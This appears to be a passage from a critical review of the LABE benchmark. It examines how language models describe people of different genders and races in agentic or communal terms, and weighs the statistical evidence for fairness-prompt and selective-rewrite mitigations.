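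In the best-known experiment in this area, on how people react to dominant women, Livingston, Rosette and Washington (*Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?*, 2012) showed participants a photograph of a fictitious executive and a description of how the executive treated an underperforming employee. Some executives demanded action and others responded with compassion (Association for Psychological Science, *Black Women Leaders Approved for Assertiveness in the Workplace*). Participants then rated how well the executive had handled the meeting and how much employees probably admired them. White women and Black men got lower ratings when they were dominant, but Black women and White men did not.

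Similarly, Richardson, Rudman and Glick reported in *Double Jeopardy or Greater Latitude* that participants found a dominant Black career woman more likeable and more hireable than a White woman described identically.

The 2012 result now looks doubtful. *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a student replication from 2023 that failed. *Registered Report: Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* (2026), a direct replication with 1,996 participants, found that Black women, White women and men all lost status when they were dominant. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect the data, so they can't adjust the analysis to suit the results.

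The failed replication is evidence about whether people penalize Black women for being dominant, not about whether they stereotype them as dominant. People could expect Black women to be dominant and still dislike it when they are. LABE tests only which descriptions a model writes, so it measures neither the stereotype nor the penalty.

A better explanation of the mismatch may be that "agentic" covers more than one quality. In *Race matters for women leaders* (2016), Rosette and colleagues separate agency into at least two dimensions, competence and dominance, and argue that racial stereotypes affect them differently. In *Addressing Agency in Intersectional Leadership* (2024), Roux also found that the type of agency matters. Participants rated competent and diligent leaders more highly, whatever the leader's race and gender.

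Wan and Chang's "achievement-oriented" definition of agentic language is closer to competence than to dominance. Biographies and reference letters are mostly praise, so a model writing one is unlikely to portray anybody as domineering. The models could therefore have learned the stereotype of the dominant Black woman without it showing up in LABE.

The results for Asian women fit this explanation. *Intersectional Invisibility in Women's Diversity Interventions* describes a roughly opposite stereotype of them, low in agency but highly competent. Asian women should therefore rank below Black women if LABE measures dominance, but could well rank above them if it measures competence. They rank higher in all nine cases, though by only 0.52 points in ChatGPT's letters. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has scored LABE's texts for competence and dominance separately.

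The results on warmth are harder to explain. *Intersectional stereotypes* describes a stereotype of White women as friendly and warm and one of Black women as angry and less warm. Yet the classifier labels more sentences as communal for Black women than for White women.

The models may respond to the word "Black" in the prompt by writing about community work, mentoring or representation. The classifier would probably label such service-oriented sentences communal. That would be a different stereotype from the one psychologists describe, and it might disappear if the prompt gave only a name. Running LABE again without the words for race, and reading a sample of the communal sentences about Black women, would test this explanation.

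## 2024 to 2026: attempts to reduce the bias, and the response to the work

In the June 2024 version, Wan and Chang also tried to reduce the bias by adding a sentence to the end of each prompt telling the model to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race". Other researchers had already used similar instructions against other kinds of bias. The table shows the average bias scores without and with the instruction. The overall score is the mean of the other three.

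| Model | Gender | Race | Intersectional | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.62 → 16.07 | 25.05 → 33.45 | 43.54 → 57.00 | 34.40 → 35.50 |
| Mistral | 51.99 → 70.48 | 28.74 → 28.88 | 56.71 → 71.84 | 45.81 → 57.06 |
| Llama3 | 50.11 → 23.04 | 46.20 → 29.42 | 74.11 → 49.61 | 56.81 → 34.02 |

The instruction cut Llama3's overall score by 40%, raised Mistral's by a quarter and barely changed ChatGPT's. The overall score fell in four of the nine combinations of model and text type and rose in the other five. For Llama3's biographies, it rose from 37.11 to 58.90, an increase of 21.79, but the paper's table lists the increase as 12.79.

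Wan and Chang describe two ways the instruction can fail. In one, which they call overshooting, the bias reverses. ChatGPT's reviews of White male professors originally had a ratio gap 5.56 points higher than its reviews of White female professors. With the instruction, the men's ratio gap was 16.84 points lower than the women's, so the women's reviews were more agentic. Most of the change came from the women's reviews, in which the share of agentic sentences rose from 33% to 46%.

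Amplification means that the original bias grows. In ChatGPT's biographies of Black people, the difference in favor of men rose from 3.38 to 18.68 points because the men's biographies became more agentic and the women's became less agentic.

Wan and Chang picked these cases to illustrate the problems, and the cases aren't typical of ChatGPT. The difference between men and women of the same race shrank in eight of ChatGPT's twelve comparisons.

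The June comparison may also be uneven. The scores without the instruction come from the full benchmark of 5,400 texts per model, but where Wan and Chang present the instruction and its results, they don't say how many texts they generated with it. In the 2025 version, they state that the mitigation tests used 96 randomly sampled prompts per text type, and they recalculate the original scores on the same prompts.

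If the June tests were equally small, the scores with the instruction would tend to be too high. Chance differences between group averages are larger when the groups are small, and any such difference raises the bias score. The effect is largest for the intersectional score, which splits the texts among eight groups, and smallest for the gender score. The June results fit this pattern fairly well. With the instruction, the intersectional score rose in five of nine cases and the race score in four, but the gender score rose in only two. So the instruction may have reduced the gender gap somewhat while a small sample made the other scores look worse.

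The matched comparison from 2025 is less favorable to the instruction, which raised the overall score in four of nine cases. The mean over all nine rose from 43.1 to 47.8. These results aren't strong evidence of harm, but they also show no dependable benefit.

### Rewriting the communal sentences

In the 2025 version, Wan and Chang propose an alternative, Mitigation via Selective Rewrite (MSR). The model first writes a text as usual, and the agency classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal. They then send the communal sentences back to the model to revise and leave the agentic ones unchanged.

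Their example is a review of a professor named Carmen, one of LABE's five names for Hispanic women. The original review is 44.44% agentic, the version with the fairness instruction is 50%, and the MSR version is 55.56%. The first and last figures are four ninths and five ninths, so changing one sentence from communal to agentic in a nine-sentence review would produce the same difference.

MSR contains no step that compares groups, so it's not obvious why it should reduce bias. It can do so because texts with more communal sentences have more sentences to rewrite. Suppose that a share $r$ of the communal sentences become agentic, and that $r$ is the same for every group. If a group's texts start out $A$ percent agentic, they end up at

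$$A' = A + r(100 - A)$$

If the same fraction $r$ of communal sentences changes for every group, the difference between any two groups shrinks to $(1 - r)$ times its original size. The bias score squares these differences, so it shrinks to $(1 - r)^2$ times its original value. In Carmen's review, one of five communal sentences changed. The same rate everywhere would cut the bias score by 36%.

This only works if rewriting succeeds about equally often for each group. Otherwise the difference between groups can grow, as it did between men and women in Mistral's professor reviews from the June test of the fairness instruction. All eight groups got more agentic reviews with the instruction, but the average ratio gap rose about 23 points for men, from −12.83 to 10.11, and about 16 for women, from −20.97 to −5.16. The difference between men and women therefore grew from 8.14 to 15.27 points, and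 the gender score more than tripled, from 36.61 to 122.53.

MSR did better than the instruction in the 2025 tests, though not consistently. It lowered the mean overall score from 43.1 for the untouched text to 34.5, while the instruction raised it to 47.8. MSR had the lowest overall score in five of the nine cases, the instruction in two, and the untouched text in two. MSR raised the score in three cases.

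A fall from 43.1 to 34.5 is a 20% reduction, but a reader would see little difference. The typical distance between a group's ratio gap and the average falls from about 6.6 to 5.9 points, or from roughly 3.3 to 2.9 agentic sentences per 100.

### How much could be chance

The baseline scores show how unstable a 96-prompt test is. Without mitigation, ChatGPT's biographies have an intersectional score of 66.31 on the full benchmark and 130.89 on the 96 sampled prompts. Sampling alone therefore changed this score by about 65 points, whereas MSR changes the overall score by less than 9 points on average.

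Sampling can also make a bias nearly vanish. One of the gender scores in the 96-prompt baseline is 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of 0.3 points between men and women. The lowest gender score for any model and text type on the full benchmark is 22.25, a difference of nearly 7 points. No mitigation method can show much improvement on a baseline of 0.05, and almost any change to the text would look like an increase in bias. (One table in the 2025 version also still uses figures from the full benchmark as its "Original" rows, so the mismatch from 2024 hasn't entirely gone away.)

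A rough calculation gives a similar picture. The t-test that Wan and Chang reported in April 2024 implies that the ratio gaps of ChatGPT's individual biographies have a standard deviation of about 32 points. If the 96 prompts divide evenly and each produces one text, there are 48 biographies per gender and 12 for each of the eight groups. The standard error of a difference between two groups with $n$ texts each is

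$$32\sqrt{2/n}$$

which is about 6.5 points for men against women and 13 points for, say, Black men against Black women. The full benchmark puts the difference between men and women at 8.49 points, so a sample of this size can barely detect the bias that the mitigation is supposed to remove.

By the same reasoning, chance should add about $32^2/12 \approx 85$ to the intersectional score, for an expected total of around 150. The reported 130.89 is reasonably close. But noise this large is probably not present in every case, because it should have raised the overall scores, and their mean is slightly lower on the sample (43.1) than on the full benchmark (45.7). Other models and text types may vary less, or Wan and Chang may have generated several texts per prompt.

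If all three options were equally good and the nine cases were independent, MSR would still come out lowest in five or more of them about one time in seven by chance.

The comparison of MSR with untouched text is probably more reliable than it appears from these numbers. MSR edits existing text, so if Wan and Chang edited the same texts they scored as the baseline, the effect of an unusual sample would be present in both scores and partly cancel out. The fairness instruction doesn't have this advantage, since the model has to write a new text. Wan and Chang could resolve most of this uncertainty by running both methods on all 5,400 prompts and reporting a confidence interval for each change. They list cost and limited resources as the reason they didn't run larger experiments.

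### What the classifier rewards

The same classifier chooses the sentences to rewrite and then scores the result, a separate problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. If it wrongly labels a sentence communal, MSR rewrites the sentence, and any edit that flips the label counts as an improvement, whether or not a human reader would notice a difference in agency. The fairness instruction doesn't use the classifier to choose edits, so the comparison favors MSR. Human ratings of the texts before and after rewriting, or scores from a classifier trained on different data, would be a much better test.

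Wan and Chang acknowledge that GPT-3.5 might have passed on its own biases to the sentences in LAC, and that their precautions may not guarantee complete fairness.

Rewriting can also change the factual claims in a text. For example, a model might change "She helped new colleagues settle in" to "She led the induction of new colleagues". The new sentence is more agentic, but it describes a different role and may be false. Such a change would matter a lot in a real reference letter, though it doesn't in LABE, where the people are fictional and the model invents everything beyond a few details in the prompt. Wan's 2023 paper had already found that models add unsupported claims to letters, and rewriting with MSR could add more. A version for real use would need to check each rewritten sentence against what the writer knows about the person.

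MSR also treats communal wording as the problem. Madera and colleagues give this some support, having found that letters with more communal wording got lower hireability ratings. But for a nurse or a teacher, a sentence about caring for others may be the most relevant one in the letter. A method that added communal sentences to men's letters could do equally well on the bias score. MSR only makes texts more agentic, so if it worked perfectly, every sentence about everyone would be agentic.

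Still, MSR has advantages over a fairness instruction. Wan and Chang suggest that prompting may fail because models don't understand what "fair" means for language agency, and MSR avoids this by giving the model specific sentences to revise. It selects those sentences by their wording, not by the person's race or gender. A user could review each changed sentence and reject the bad ones, which isn't possible when a fairness instruction changes the whole text. MSR also takes little compute, because its classifier is small and processes 100 texts in less than a minute on a single graphics card. Wan and Chang call it "a promising research direction" in the abstract, which seems about right. Their stronger claim there that the results "prove" MSR more effective and reliable than prompting goes well beyond what nine small tests can support.

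### Reception and later studies

The paper won the best paper award in June 2024 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing whose proceedings Chang co-edited. In July 2025 it appeared as a long paper at the main ACL conference in Vienna, one of the field's leading conferences. The award and the acceptance do not show that anyone had repeated the experiments.

Later studies have examined agentic and communal language in other settings. The closest to LABE is *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing assisted by a language model. In one part, the researchers had a model write essays from biographies of men and women, then used an agency classifier to measure the share of agentic sentences in each essay. With a neutral prompt, this share averaged 61.0% across 400 essays for men and 59.1% across 400 essays for women.

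The difference of 1.9 sentences per 100 is in the usual direction but smaller than any of LABE's, which range from 3.3 to 5.8 per 100 for the three models. Given the spread of the scores, it could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 4 per 100. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less biased than those in LABE, because the essays were based on biographies, and ChatGPT's letters also showed a smaller gender difference when the prompt included a biography.

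The same researchers also tried a deliberately biased prompt. It had no significant effect on the essays about men, but it lowered the agentic share in those about women by more than one and a half standard deviations. Prompts can therefore have a large effect on agency, at least when they push toward the stereotype, which makes it less likely that Wan and Chang's fairness instruction failed simply because agency is hard to change with a prompt. Their instruction also named "language agency" without defining it, and a more concrete one might have worked better.

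*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines the wording of job advertisements rather than descriptions of people. The researchers had six models act as recruiters and score candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs advertised in either agentic or communal language. Female candidates scored 0.82 points lower when the advertisement was agentic, while scores for male candidates did not change significantly. Each group had 120 scores, and the result for women remained clearly significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers varied the parts of the advertisement separately, the effect came mainly from the job description.

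This is a different kind of bias from the one LABE measures, but if a company uses one model to write letters and another to screen applicants, the wording could affect the outcome at both stages. For MSR to be useful in hiring, a more agentic letter would have to help a woman applying for a job with an agentic advertisement, and the experiment doesn't test this.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) extends the subject to persuasive writing and reports stereotypical gender patterns there. It draws on the same psychological research into agentic and communal content.

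Very little has been published on agentic and communal wording in models released since 2025. None of these later studies reruns LABE, whose own results cover only three models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models follow instructions much better than those three, so the fairness instruction in particular could give quite different results today.
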